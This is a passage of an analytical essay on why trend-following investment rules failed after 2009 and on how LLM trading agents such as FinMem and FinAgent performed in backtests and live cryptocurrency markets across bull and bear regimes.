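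Goulding and colleagues measured how much those changes of direction hurt returns, using futures on 11 share indices, eight government bonds and 24 commodities from 1990 to 2022. They defined a turning point as a month in which the slow and fast trend signals disagree. In a market with eight or more turning points in a year, the 12-month rule typically had a Sharpe ratio below −1.25.

They also combined the markets into one portfolio, weighted the three asset classes equally, and scaled it to an annual volatility of 10 per cent. Years with 0.47 more turning points per market (one standard deviation) had returns about 8.9 percentage points lower on average. The portfolio earned 6.4 per cent in an average year, so an otherwise average year with that many extra turning points would have lost about 2.5 per cent. The fitted line explains 69 per cent of the variation in annual returns.

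Volatility, by contrast, explained almost none of the rule's performance. The correlation between a market's volatility and its number of turning points was 0.07, and when Goulding and colleagues sorted the results by volatility, the rule did about equally well in calm and rough years. A market can make large swings while following a steady trend, or drift sideways in small moves that reverse every few weeks. A monitor that tracks only volatility would therefore miss frequent turning points, the condition that hurts this rule most. Momentum crashes in individual shares, however, do come when volatility is high.

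The fitted line probably overstates the effect. Goulding and colleagues compared each year's returns with the number of turning points in that same year, so the line explains returns after the fact and doesn't forecast them. Part of the relationship is also close to true by definition, because a year in which the two signals often disagree has little room for a long trend. And the count ignores how severe each turn is. In 2020, when the pandemic hit markets, there were fewer turning points than usual, yet the 12-month rule lost 8.5 per cent. The fitted line leaves out 2020, and including it lowers the share of variation explained from 69 to 56 per cent.

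### Moving-average rules in bull and bear markets

A moving-average rule compares today's price with an average of past prices. One version holds shares while the price is above its ten-month average and cash while it is below. Some of the long record of these rules is wrong. Valeriy Zakamulin, a finance professor in Norway, re-ran a published study that had found extraordinary profits and traced them to look-ahead bias. Alpha Architect's *The Moving Average Research King Valeriy Zakamulin* (2016) reports that the corrected rule was at best marginally better than buy and hold, and statistically indistinguishable from it.

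*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Moving Average Trading Strategies* (Zakamulin, 2015) tested several such rules on 155 years of US share prices. The rules gave many false signals in both bull and bear markets, but tended to beat the market during bear markets. Zakamulin found no statistically significant advantage over buy and hold in the second half of the sample.

CXO Advisory's *Long-run Moving Average Horse Race for Timing the U.S. Stock Market* gives figures from an earlier draft. Zakamulin dated bull and bear markets by their peaks and troughs, which is possible only in hindsight. The 41 bull markets lasted 29 months on average and gained 65 per cent, and the 40 bear markets lasted about 16 months and lost 24 per cent. The rules identified the current state only 1 to 3 per cent more accurately than buy and hold, which amounts to always predicting a bull market.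 On average, they lost money in bear markets, though less than the market did.

The claim that the rules protect investors in bear markets is true only in a limited sense, because the rules earned most of their advantage in the bear markets of five decades: the 1870s, 1900s, 1930s, 1970s and 2000s. In between, one of the rules lagged the market from the early 1930s to the late 1960s, and again from the late 1970s to the early 2000s.

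Zakamulin's later work separates recognising a market state from choosing a position in it. He used data up to 1997 to estimate the best position for each state that trend rules detect (Alpha Architect, 2026). In many cases the best position in a bear market was close to zero, whereas the standard rule is fully short. Over 1998–2025 his positions had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.51 across 18 sets of US share portfolios, compared with 0.21 for the standard rule.

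The four-state figures from Garg and colleagues in the last section support this. The 12-month rule is short after both bear and rebound months, and across the two together the market's next-month return averaged about −1 per cent a year. Shorting the market whenever its past-year return was negative therefore earned very little and carried the full risk of a rebound, so a rule that labels the state correctly can still respond to it badly.

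### The break after 2009

Trend following was weak nearly everywhere in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. In the simulation by Goulding and colleagues, the 12-month rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.07 from 1990 to 2008 and 0.06 from 2009 to 2022. The Sharpe ratios of actual funds fell less. For the bank Société Générale's index of large trend-following funds, the ratio fell from about 0.41 in 2000–2009 to 0.21 in 2010–2019. The index's worst drawdown, a loss of more than 20 per cent, lasted from April 2015 to January 2019.

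*Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (Kurth, Eisler and colleagues, 2026) examined the break in about 100 futures contracts from 1995 to 2025. The study's trend signals compare a short moving average of prices with one four times as long. The fastest signal uses 5 and 20 days, and the slowest uses 50 and 200. Two of the four researchers, Adam Rej and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, work at Capital Fund Management, which runs trend-following strategies.

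| Moving averages (days) | Sharpe ratio, 1995–2009 | Sharpe ratio, 2009–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 10 and 40 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 20 and 80 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 50 and 200 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Faster signals did slightly better than slower ones before the break and worse afterwards. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. The fastest signal fell by 0.72, about twice the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The slowest fell by 0.30, which is less than one standard error of the difference and could easily be luck.

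Kurth and colleagues then tested three popular explanations and rejected all of them.

Crowding, the idea that too much money chased the same trades, seems a poor explanation for the lost profits. The money in trend-following funds peaked in 2022, years after the profits had gone. Trading volumes rose sharply from 2018, which should have eased any crowding, but the profits did not return. Kurth and colleagues estimate that the funds' own effect on prices lowered their Sharpe ratio by only about 0.1. When they recalculated the results with every trade made at the same day's closing price and no trading costs, the fast signals still earned nothing, which means those signals had stopped predicting prices.

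The move from trading floors to electronic markets is a poor explanation for the break, because the move was gradual and the break was abrupt. The timing also doesn't match across markets. Share-index futures went electronic more than five years before their trends failed, and interest-rate futures went electronic early without any decline.

The third is a change in how trend followers' trades interact with other orders. Around 2010, the orders waiting in the market shifted from favouring trend followers to opposing them. This happened in both commodities and currencies, but trend profits disappeared only in currencies.

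Tick size, the smallest amount by which an exchange lets a price move, did separate the failed trends from the surviving ones. Kurth and colleagues divided each contract's tick by its typical daily price move and split the contracts in half by this ratio. Sharpe ratios fell from about 0.8 to roughly zero in the small-tick half, but only from about 1.4 to between 1.0 and 1.2 in the large-tick half.

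Their explanation is that trend followers partly create the trends they profit from. When a price rises, they buy, which pushes the price up further and draws in more buyers. This works only if they can buy in size at a reasonable cost. After 2008, high-frequency trading firms largely took over the role of standing ready to buy and sell. These firms aim to hold almost nothing for long, so they pull their orders when they detect a large, predictable stream of buying. Enough orders remain in contracts with large ticks, where many queue at each price, but in contracts with small ticks the orders are spread thinly over many prices and trend followers quickly run out of sellers. On this account, trend followers therefore gave up fast trading in the small-tick contracts, and without their buying the trends no longer grew.

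On days with small price moves, trend profits continued at the same pace in both halves, and the losses after 2009 came entirely from days with large moves. This fits the explanation, because high-frequency firms have the most reason to withdraw on days with large moves.

The evidence for the mechanism is still indirect. Kurth and colleagues infer the firms' withdrawal from the orders visible in the market, and note that data on the firms' own holdings would give a sharper test. Tick size is also hard to separate from asset class, since nearly all bond futures have large ticks while most share-index and currency futures have small ones. The best evidence that tick size itself matters comes from commodities, where tick sizes are more mixed and fast trends faded in the half with smaller ticks but survived in the half with larger ones.

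### More turning points or a changed market?

Goulding and colleagues instead explain the same weak years by more frequent turning points. From 2009 to 2019 the average market had 4.80 turning points a year, compared with 4.54 in the other years of their sample. Nine of those eleven years were at or above the median.

On their fitted line, 0.26 extra turning points correspond to a return about 5 percentage points a year lower. At the same 10 per cent volatility, the portfolio actually returned about 9 points a year less in 2009–2019 than in the other years. More frequent turning points would explain a little over half of that shortfall, and the rest must come from larger losses at each turn or smaller gains in between.

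In the notation of the last section, the turning-point explanation is that the frequencies f changed while the returns μ in each state stayed the same. A bad mix of states can pass, so an owner might reasonably wait. If Kurth and colleagues are right, some of the μ's also changed, so the same price pattern now leads to a different return. A long backtest is then misleading because it averages in profits that are no longer available. They see no plausible way for the lost profits to return unless firms again change how they supply liquidity.

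The two explanations may also overlap. If trend followers no longer reinforce young trends, more of those trends will die out and show up as turning points. The extra turning points would then be a result of the changed market. Counting turning points separately for small-tick and large-tick contracts would help to settle this, but neither paper does so.

The papers also report different results on signal speed. In the simulation by Goulding and colleagues, the slow rule's Sharpe ratio fell at least as far as the fast one's, from 1.07 to 0.06 for the 12-month rule and from 0.61 to 0.01 for the 1-month rule. Kurth and colleagues found that slow signals kept more than half of their Sharpe ratio. The two teams used different contracts and end dates, and only Kurth and colleagues adjusted each position for the contract's volatility. It is risky to conclude that slow trend following survived,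 because the result depends on how the researcher builds the portfolio.

Trend following has recovered strongly at least once. The frequency of turning points moved back towards its earlier level in 2021 and 2022. According to *Trend following's bumper returns mask fading convexity*, the Société Générale index was at one point up more than 26 per cent for the year, its best result ever. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that trend following as a whole is dead. The evidence best fits a narrower claim, that fast trends in small-tick contracts are gone and slower ones went through a bad spell.

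### How long a break takes to recognise

A strategy that has stopped working is at first hard to tell from one that is having bad luck. The last section's formula for the t-statistic implies that a fall in the Sharpe ratio becomes twice as large as its uncertainty after about (2 / fall)² years. That is nearly eight years for the fastest signal's fall of 0.72 and 44 years for the slowest signal's fall of 0.30. Both figures are too low, because they treat the earlier Sharpe ratio as known exactly.

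*Two centuries of trend following* (Lempérière, Deremble and colleagues, 2014) simulated a trend rule with a horizon of about five months on futures since 1960 and on older share, bond and commodity prices going back to 1800. The t-statistic was above 10, and the rule did not lose money over any ten-year period. All five authors worked at Capital Fund Management, and one of them, Bouchaud, is also an author of the 2026 paper.

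By then the strategy had been flat since 2011. They judged this fully compatible with ordinary fluctuation, and the arithmetic supports this. A drawdown for a strategy with Sharpe ratio S typically lasts about 1/S² years, which is two years for a ratio of 0.7, and four years is not exceptional. They also noticed that much faster trends, over about three days, had faded since 1990 and seemed to have vanished by 2003. They had no mechanism to explain this and wrote that finding one would be highly valuable, but the tick-size explanation came only twelve years later.

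The conclusion that slow trends persisted after 2009 was reasonable and may still be right. But it would have been just as reasonable if slow trends had ended that year, because two centuries of data gave a very certain estimate of the average return without making a change in that average any easier to detect.

### Fund results in 2025 and 2026

Trend-following futures funds, often called CTAs (commodity trading advisers), fell 9.7 per cent in choppy markets in the first half of 2025, according to PivotalPath research figures reported by Connect Money. They then recovered as trends in interest rates, currencies and commodities became more persistent. HedgeNordic (2025) groups Nordic trend-following, macro and managed-futures hedge funds into one category, which was down 3.5 per cent for the year by the end of November. It was the only category to lose money, while funds that pick shares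 to buy and short had gained 9.1 per cent. Mannix (2025), in *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget*, reports that managers were looking for ways to make the strategy less vulnerable to reversals.

Reversals can also reduce the gains of a profitable year. Institutional Investor's *CTAs Hit Trouble as Market Trends Reverse* reports that an index of trend-following funds lost 2.7 per cent in one July, nearly halving its gain for the year.

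Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that in late November 2026 CTAs were still short the main US share indices, although shares had recently recovered. Trend followers had been hurt by this position before. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, was moving by 3 to 6 per cent a day. The short positions will lose money if the recovery lasts and make money if the fall resumes.

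A month earlier, Hedgeweek's *Trend-following hedge funds suffer worst week since 2024 amid tech sell-off* reported figures for systematic long/short funds, which use models to buy some shares and short others. Those funds lost 2 per cent in the week and were still up 18.7 per cent for the year. Because they are a different group from trend-following funds, their results are not evidence about trend following.

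This evidence doesn't show whether the weak years reflect a passing regime or a permanent break. Trend funds with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.4 would lose money in about one year in three, compared with one in two if the true ratio were zero, so a single losing year is weak evidence for either view. In *Does Trend-Following's Recent Struggle Signal That the Strategy Is Structurally Broken?*, written for the investment adviser Cambridge Associates, Ooi recommends staying invested because the next trends may be near. That advice is good only if the earlier regime returns, and following it would otherwise be expensive.

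### Four predictions for AI agents

If AI agents fail as these strategies did, the record supports four predictions about agents tested in only one regime. These predictions are analogies drawn from fixed rules and a small number of crises, so each includes a result that would count against it.

1. Good average results will hide losses tied to one state. Momentum earned 17.9 per cent a year while 14 of its 15 worst months followed a market fall. If the same holds for an AI agent, sorting its results by the conditions it faced will show that a small share of conditions produced most of the losses. Losses spread evenly across conditions would count against this.

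2. Losses will gather at turning points. A trend rule loses most when its evidence comes from the old regime and its results from the new one. An agent that relies on recent history, such as a memory of its own past decisions, should therefore do worst soon after a change and improve as its history catches up. If its losses stay level for as long as the new conditions last, the problem is more likely a gap in what the agent can do than a delay in adapting.

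3. Errors will differ between rising and falling conditions. In bear markets momentum lost about twice as much from a market rise as it gained from an equal fall, and moving-average rules helped in bear markets while lagging for decades otherwise. A trading agent should likewise make errors of a different size or kind in each direction, and a test in one direction would say little about the other. Similar errors in both would count against this. Many tasks outside finance have no counterpart to rising and falling prices, so this prediction has the narrowest reach.

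4. People will recognise a permanent break late. Its early results look like bad luck, and a long record of success makes bad luck the more believable explanation. The comparison with finance is weakest here, because a trend strategy yields only a few independent results a year. If an agent's success rate drops from 95 to 90 per cent, around 150 independently scored tasks are enough to make the drop stand out, and a busy agent might complete those in a day. Prompt recognition in such cases would show that the delay comes from scarce feedback, and would limit the prediction to agents whose mistakes take months to show up.

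## Backtests of AI trading agents in bull and bear markets

Few studies of AI trading agents can test these predictions, because few report separate results for different kinds of market. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies and found that only four reported such results. Of the ten that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more.

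Li and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using their backtesting system, FINSABER, to run two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on two decades of US share prices. Each agent decides every day whether to buy, sell or hold a given stock. FinMem gives its language model a layered memory and a trader persona with a set risk tolerance. FinAgent adds software tools and the ability to read price charts.

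### How FINSABER works

FINSABER covers 2004 to 2024 in one-year windows. At the start of each window, a selection method picks a few companies from the S&P 500 list at that time, which includes some that later went bankrupt or left the stock exchange. Using today's list would leave out most of the failures, an error called survivorship bias. The agents may use up to two years of earlier data and then trade each stock through the window on prices, news and company filings. They pay commission and can't sell short.

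Li and colleagues chose the stocks in four ways: at random, by strong recent returns, by low recent volatility, and with a routine from another trading agent, FinCon. That routine favours stocks with a high Sharpe ratio and a low correlation with the others. Each method yielded between 63 and 91 different companies over the two decades.

The published results are averages over single stocks, since the agents never managed a portfolio. A few very large gains can raise such an average without improving the typical result. On stocks with strong recent returns, FinAgent earned an average of 14.0 per cent a year, compared with 9.9 per cent for buy and hold, but its average Sharpe ratio was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buy and hold.

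### FinMem and Tesla

FinMem's best-known result came from trading Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023, when it reportedly gained 62 per cent while Tesla fell by 20 per cent. Li and colleagues reran the test on the same dates with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and then tested FinMem on longer periods and other stocks.

| Test | FinMem's Sharpe ratio | Buy and hold |
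|---|---|---|
| Tesla, six months, as first reported | 2.68 | −0.34 |
| Tesla, same dates, GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | −0.34 |
| Tesla, same dates, GPT-4o | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Tesla, all available years to 2024 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Randomly chosen stocks, 2004–2024 | −0.25 | 0.32 |

Some of the drop in the reruns may come from details that the original study left out, such as its exact trading costs. Some probably comes from backtest overfitting because, according to Xu and colleagues, FinMem's developers picked the risk setting that earned the most during the test period itself. Chance is also a large factor, since even a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 falls just short of the 2.8 needed for significance in a six-month test.

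The last two rows separate the effect of the dates from the effect of the stock. On Tesla, FinMem earned slightly more than buy and hold over the long period, 42 per cent a year against 38. It did much worse on stocks that were not chosen for their fame. Tesla was one of the best-performing stocks of its era, and a developer choosing test stocks in 2023 knew that. FinMem's long-run failure therefore has at least as much to do with the choice of stocks as with the choice of dates, and a longer test on the same famous companies would have missed much of it.

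### Results in bull and bear years

Li and colleagues sorted the one-year windows with the 20 per cent rule described earlier and averaged the Sharpe ratios in each group.

| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years | Gap to buy and hold, bull | Gap to buy and hold, bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 | – | – |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 | −0.49 | −0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 | −0.80 | −0.69 |

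FinAgent and FinMem trailed buy and hold in both bull and bear markets. According to the paper's text, FinAgent halved buy and hold's bear-market shortfall, but the reported figures show that FinAgent's ratio was worse, at −0.38 compared with −0.28. The comparison was perhaps meant to be with FinMem, whose ratio was more than twice as bad as FinAgent's.

No active strategy beat buy and hold in bull years. Three simple active strategies had positive Sharpe ratios in every regime: ARIMA, a standard statistical forecast from past prices; a rule that trades when a price leaves a band based on its recent daily range; and "Turn of the Month", which holds shares only from about five days before month-end to three business days into the next month. Turn of the Month uses no market information, so its good result in falling markets could easily be luck.

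The reinforcement-learning strategies, programs that learn to trade by trial and error in a simulated market, ranked in the middle. One, A2C, gained from part of the market's rises and limited its losses in falls. The performance of two others, PPO and SAC, varied with volatility and fell behind ARIMA's when conditions changed. On randomly chosen stocks over the whole period, the four reinforcement-learning strategies had Sharpe ratios between 0.09 and 0.18, compared with −0.25 for FinMem, 0.09 for FinAgent and 0.32 for buy and hold.

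### The only bear year is 2008

The "bear years" in these results appear to be a single year. According to YCharts' *S&P 500 Annual Return*, the index rose every year from 2004 to 2007, fell 38.5 per cent in 2008, and had no other annual fall of 20 per cent or more up to 2023. All the bear-market examples that Li and colleagues show also come from 2008.

The rule counts 2022 as sideways, although most investors remember it as a bear market. It measures from the close on the first trading day, which gives a fall of 19.95 per cent, a twentieth of a point short of the 20 per cent threshold. *2022 S&P 500 Return*, by PK, puts the fall at 19.4 per cent from the last close of 2021 and 19.6 per cent from the first opening price of 2022.

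The same detail probably explains why a 2009 example appears among the sideways markets. The index gained 23.5 per cent that year, but about 3 points of the gain came on the first trading day, which the rule leaves out. Without that day, the gain is just under 20 per cent.

The bear-market averages therefore come from a few stocks in one financial crisis. They can't show how the agents would behave in a slow decline like 2022 or a crash that reverses within weeks, as in 2020. Like the trend rule in the earlier example of the two falls, FinMem or FinAgent might do badly in a short bear market and well in a long one.

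### Too cautious or badly timed?

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too conservative in bull markets and too aggressive in bear markets. That conclusion is about how much stock the agents held, which the Sharpe ratio does not measure. An investor who always keeps half the money in stocks and earns the risk-free rate on the rest has half the excess return and half the volatility of an investor who holds only stocks, so their ratios are the same. A low ratio in a bull year may mean that an agent held too little stock or held it on the wrong days.

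The Sharpe ratio can even give a more cautious investor a worse score in a bear market. Li and colleagues count a day out of the market as earning nothing, but their Sharpe ratio still subtracts a risk-free rate of 3 per cent a year. Suppose a stock falls by 40 per cent in a year with a volatility of 40 per cent. An investor fully invested in it has a ratio of (−40 − 3) / 40, or about −1.1. An investor who keeps 90 per cent in cash loses only 4 per cent, with a volatility of 4 per cent, but has a lower ratio of (−4 − 3) / 4, or about −1.8.

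This effect is probably too small to explain FinMem's results. On randomly chosen stocks, FinMem's volatility averaged 21 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for buy and hold, so it can't have spent most of its time in cash. FinAgent's averaged 26 per cent, so it doesn't seem to have traded cautiously either. But these averages combine all the years, and the claim is about differences between regimes.

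In individual examples, FinAgent made no trades in some rising markets, which supports the charge of excessive caution. But it was also inactive in some falling and sideways markets, so the caution wasn't specific to rising ones. Its trader preference was set to "aggressive", which makes it hard to attribute its behaviour to the model's natural tendencies.

The main evidence of aggression in bear markets is FinMem's trading in Deere, the tractor maker, in 2008. FinMem's drawdown approached 75 per cent, while the index's was about 50 per cent. But single stocks often fall further than the index in a crash, so FinMem should be compared with an investor who simply held Deere. The paper doesn't include that comparison.

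A simpler explanation, that FinMem traded too much and badly in every regime, fits its results at least as well. It spent five to nine times as large a share on commissions as FinAgent, and its gap to buy and hold was similar in bull years (0.80) and in 2008 (0.69). The third prediction in the last section was that errors would differ between rising and falling markets. FinMem's similar gaps count mildly against that prediction, while FinAgent trailed mostly in bull years, which fits it. Neither result is strong evidence, because there was only one bear year.

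### Models that remember the test period

GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023 and so cover nearly all of FINSABER's two-decade test period. The model may therefore have learned how markets moved during the test. Li and colleagues accept this and argue that such leakage could only have helped the agents, which makes their poor results stronger evidence against them.

Leakage seems to inflate some backtests. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested FinMem, FinAgent and three other agents on GPT-4o in two half-year periods, one in 2021 and one in late 2024, after the model's training cutoff. The market rose by about 13 to 14 per cent in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50 to 72 per cent lower in the later one, with FinMem's falling the most. Their Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62 per cent.

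*Profit Mirage* attributes the drop to memory, and GPT-4o and two other models did answer questions about past price trends with about 90 per cent accuracy. But Xu and colleagues point out that market conditions also differ before and after a cutoff, so a decline alone can't identify memorisation. Although market returns were equal in the two periods, the agents may have suited the market of 2021 better for some other reason. The market also rose in both periods, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents perform when it falls.

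A second test in *Profit Mirage* altered the news, prices and indicators that the agents received. FinMem kept the same prediction in 82 per cent of cases and FinAgent in 72 per cent. *Profit Mirage* treats this as a sign that the agents were reciting remembered outcomes. However, an agent that always predicts a rise would keep its prediction every time without remembering anything. The test does establish that the agents often ignored large changes in their inputs, which is a reason to doubt that they will adapt to a new regime.

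Researchers can also hide details that a model might recognise. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, replaced the names of Chinese stocks with codes and the dates with day numbers. They then asked ten leading models to identify the stock and date from the data, and none succeeded in more than 1.5 per cent of cases. When one model, Step-3.5-Flash, was given only a list of stocks, it traded if it could see the real identifiers and stayed in cash if it could not.

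Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran the same models on US shares with and without real names and dates. Agents given the names and dates had a market beta 0.21 higher on average, and a higher beta in 38 of 43 pairs, but they were no better at picking stocks. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, recalled the price moves of 2022 well when asked directly, but its forecasts for that year were no better with the names than without.

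This weakens the argument that leakage could only have helped FinMem and FinAgent. Both were given real company names, and recognizing them may have changed how much stock the agents held without improving their trades. Their average results were still poor, but some of the difference between regimes could come from what GPT-4o mini's training data contained about 2008.

Testing a model only on data from after its training cutoff avoids using years it was trained on, but leaves only a short recent period. The last calendar year to count as a bear market under the 20 per cent rule was 2008, long before any of these models existed, so a clean test of a new model usually covers only one regime. To test the model in a long bear market, a researcher has to use earlier years that may be in its training data and disguise them as well as possible.

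### Newer models in rising and falling markets

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2 on 20 large US stocks. The main test ran from March to June 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, and eight of the 13 models earned more than a passive portfolio of the same stocks. A second test compared a downturn (January to April 2025) with an upturn (May to August). Every agent did worse than the passive portfolio in the downturn and better than it in the upturn.

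Zhu and colleagues ran their ten models on masked Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026, when the index rose 37 per cent. Wang tested six models, from a small open-weight model to mid-size commercial ones, in a rally in 2026, the slow decline of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The table compares the agents with buy and hold, using Sharpe ratios for FINSABER and returns for the others.

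| Backtest | Rising market | Falling market |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (FINSABER) | Both agents behind | Both agents behind |
| Chen and colleagues | All agents ahead | All agents behind |
| Zhu and colleagues | Five of ten ahead | No separate result for the ten models |
| Wang | All six models behind | All six models ahead |

In the complete rows, newer models were ahead only in the rising market, only in the falling market, or in neither, but never in both. The tests differ in their stocks, prompts, costs and dates, and any of these could reverse the result. Chen and colleagues, for example, charged no trading costs. In their test, GPT-OSS-120B went from last place in the downturn to first in the upturn. An owner who picked a model on its results in one of those periods could have ended up with the worst one for the next.

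Agents that did well in a rising market had often taken more risk. Zhu and colleagues found that market and style exposure explained most of their agents' returns, where "style" means a lean towards stocks with a shared trait. Their agents leaned towards volatile stocks that had recently moved. Nine of the ten models lost money on their choice of individual stocks within those styles. Such a lean can increase gains in a rally and losses in a fall, so the five models that beat the index over those two years may have been more exposed rather than more skilful.

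Wang measures the share of each agent's money in stocks, which FINSABER does not. With names and dates hidden, the agents held an average of 57 per cent of their money in stocks each day in the 2026 rally, 44 per cent in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2020. This supports half of the claim about FinMem and FinAgent. The newer agents were too cautious to keep up in a rising market, but they were also cautious in the falling market of 2022, which is why they lost less that year.

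The averages make it possible to separate caution from timing. The next table compares the average return of the 16 masked runs in each period with what an investor would have earned by keeping the agents' average share invested in all 56 of the benchmark's stocks throughout.

| Period | Average share in stocks (%) | All 56 stocks (%) | Same share held throughout (%) | Agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
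| 2026 rally | 57 | +11.4 | +6.5 | +5.5 |
| 2022 decline | 44 | −12.4 | −5.5 | −4.0 |
| 2020 crash and rebound | 49 | +40.1 | +19.6 | +8.9 |

The calculation is rough because it leaves out trading costs and interest on cash. In the rally and the slow decline, the agents earned about as much as a fixed mix would have, but in 2020 they earned less than half as much. GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounts for six of the 16 runs, did badly that year. Counting each model once raises the agents' return to 12.5 per cent, still well below that of the fixed mix. The choice of stocks probably didn't cause the shortfall, because returns were about the same on average when Wang replaced each holding with a random stock.

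Timing is a better explanation. The agents sold as the market fell and bought back late, as a trend-following rule would. They had 69 per cent of their money in stocks when the market peaked on 19 February 2020, 14 per cent at the low on 23 March, and only 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

In a separate experiment, three models traded nine stocks and index funds and were allowed to sell short. In 2022 short selling added 9.0 points to their returns, because the market kept falling after they went short. In 2020 it reduced their returns by 14.4 points, because they went short after the crash and the market then rose. Trend following likewise gains in sustained declines and loses when the market reverses quickly.

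These results fit the second prediction, that losses cluster at turning points, better than the idea that agents are bold in bear markets and timid in bull markets. They may also explain why all of Chen and colleagues' agents lagged the passive portfolio in early 2025. Those agents started with only cash, and one that just held less stock than the portfolio would have lost less. An agent could do worse only by choosing worse stocks or trading at worse times. US shares fell sharply in early April 2025 and rebounded within weeks, which would have hurt an agent that sold on the way down, but the study does not report how much stock the agents held.

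The agents' resemblance to trend followers may come as much from the prompt as from the model. The agents in Wang's test saw moving averages, recent returns and a label for the market's regime, such as "risk-off", all of which lag prices. News made little difference in the crash. Two of the models lost 16.6 per cent from peak to low with headlines and 15.9 per cent without them. An instruction to keep 30 per cent in cash in uncertain or risk-off markets lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by 30 points. An agent's caution in a backtest therefore depends on the whole set-up, and a developer who changes the prompt has to test the agent again.

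Wang's simple trend-following strategy, which trades individual stocks on moving averages, returned 19.0 per cent in the 2026 rally and 67.4 per cent in 2020, more than any of the agents, and lost 5.9 per cent in 2022. It did well in 2020 because it held winning stocks for months. The list of 56 companies also helped, because they are all large today and many were among that year's winners. The agents chose from the same list but spent much of the rebound in cash.

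## AI agents trading in live markets

A language model can't have been trained on prices that don't exist yet, so live tests avoid the leakage that affects backtests. Live tests also show what owners ask their agents to do and how agents respond to one another's trades.

However, none of the live records below lasted more than ten weeks, whereas FINSABER covers two decades, so each live record may cover only one regime. Most contests also run each model only once. When Wang backtested a model twice, changing only the random seed, the two returns differed by an average of 5.2 points. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that nobody can repeat a live run later to check it.

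### Two fleets of agents in cryptocurrency markets

The largest record of live trading by AI agents comes from DX Research Group, a laboratory that runs platforms where people set up agents to trade. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton et al., 2026) describes two fleets of agents.

The first traded for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Owners put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts called vaults, each run by one agent. The agents all used the same model, Qwen3-235B. They traded 12 memecoins (tokens based on jokes, with little value beyond what the next buyer will pay) and paid a 2.3 per cent fee on every trade. Owners could adjust five sliders, including risk and trade size, and write a strategy in plain words, but only the agents chose the trades. The median vault ended with about half its money, and 16 per cent made a profit.

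The second fleet traded for 69 days, from 8 June to 15 August 2026. It had 500 to 599 agents, depending on how one counts, with about 100 active at a time. Most had 10,000 simulated dollars and traded at live prices, while a few users put in real money. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a rising or falling price with leverage. A trader with leverage of 5 sets aside $1,000 to hold a position worth $5,000, so a 1 per cent price move changes the value of that $1,000 by 5 per cent. If the price moves nearly 20 per cent against the trader, the exchange closes the position by force, which is called a liquidation.

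### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

Barton and colleagues took 6,400 positions that the second fleet had closed by 24 July and sorted them into six equal bands by the market's volatility in the 24 hours before each trade. Results are in basis points (hundredths of a per cent).

| Volatility band | Hourly volatility (%) | Median leverage | Median position ($) | Liquidations (%) | Median result (basis points) |
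|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31 | 5.0 | 3,500 | 0.7 | −10.6 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 5.0 | 4,000 | 2.2 | −34.3 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 5.0 | 5,000 | 4.6 | −44.5 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 5.0 | 5,140 | 3.9 | −49.0 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 5.0 | 5,405 | 3.6 | −54.9 |
| 6 (wildest) | 1.75 | 5.0 | 5,000 | 4.3 | −98.2 |

Median leverage was 5 in every volatility band, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile band as in the least volatile. An agent with leverage of 5 in the least volatile band would have had to cut it to about 0.9 in the most volatile band to keep the risk on its deposit constant. The agents tended to take larger positions in more volatile markets.

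Liquidations rose from 0.7 to 4.3 per cent, with all of the increase between the first and third bands. The median result worsened from each band to the next. Liquidations were only part of the reason, since the median still fell from −8.5 to −53.6 basis points without them. From the second band upwards, the median loss was between 0.45 and 0.70 times the band's hourly volatility. This is roughly what one would expect if the agents traded the same way in every band while price moves grew larger.

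Owners' settings explained leverage much better than market conditions did. Each step on the five-point risk slider added about 0.43 to an agent's leverage, and lasting differences between agents accounted for 60 per cent of the variation. When owners wrote a leverage figure into the strategy, the agents followed it closely.

Liquidations also depended on the agents' settings. Agents with a momentum strategy and the highest trading frequency accounted for about 11 per cent of positions but 128 of the 205 liquidations. About 18 per cent of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4 per cent of all other positions. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

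The earlier prediction was that a small share of conditions would produce most of an agent's losses. Losses were concentrated, since liquidations were 3 per cent of positions and 74 per cent of gross losses. But they were concentrated more in one combination of settings than in one kind of market, and an owner who sorted the results only by market conditions would have missed that.

About 78 per cent of the fleet's entries were bets on rising prices, compared with about 60 per cent among human retail traders on the same exchange. Over the four days to 15 August, the agents made money on 41 per cent of completed trades and the human traders on 50 per cent. The comparison is rough, because four days is a short period and the human sample comes from a leaderboard, which may leave out people who lost money and quit. Fees explain only part of the fleet's losses. By 26 July it had lost $217,000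 with a uniform fee applied, and it would have lost $148,000 without fees.

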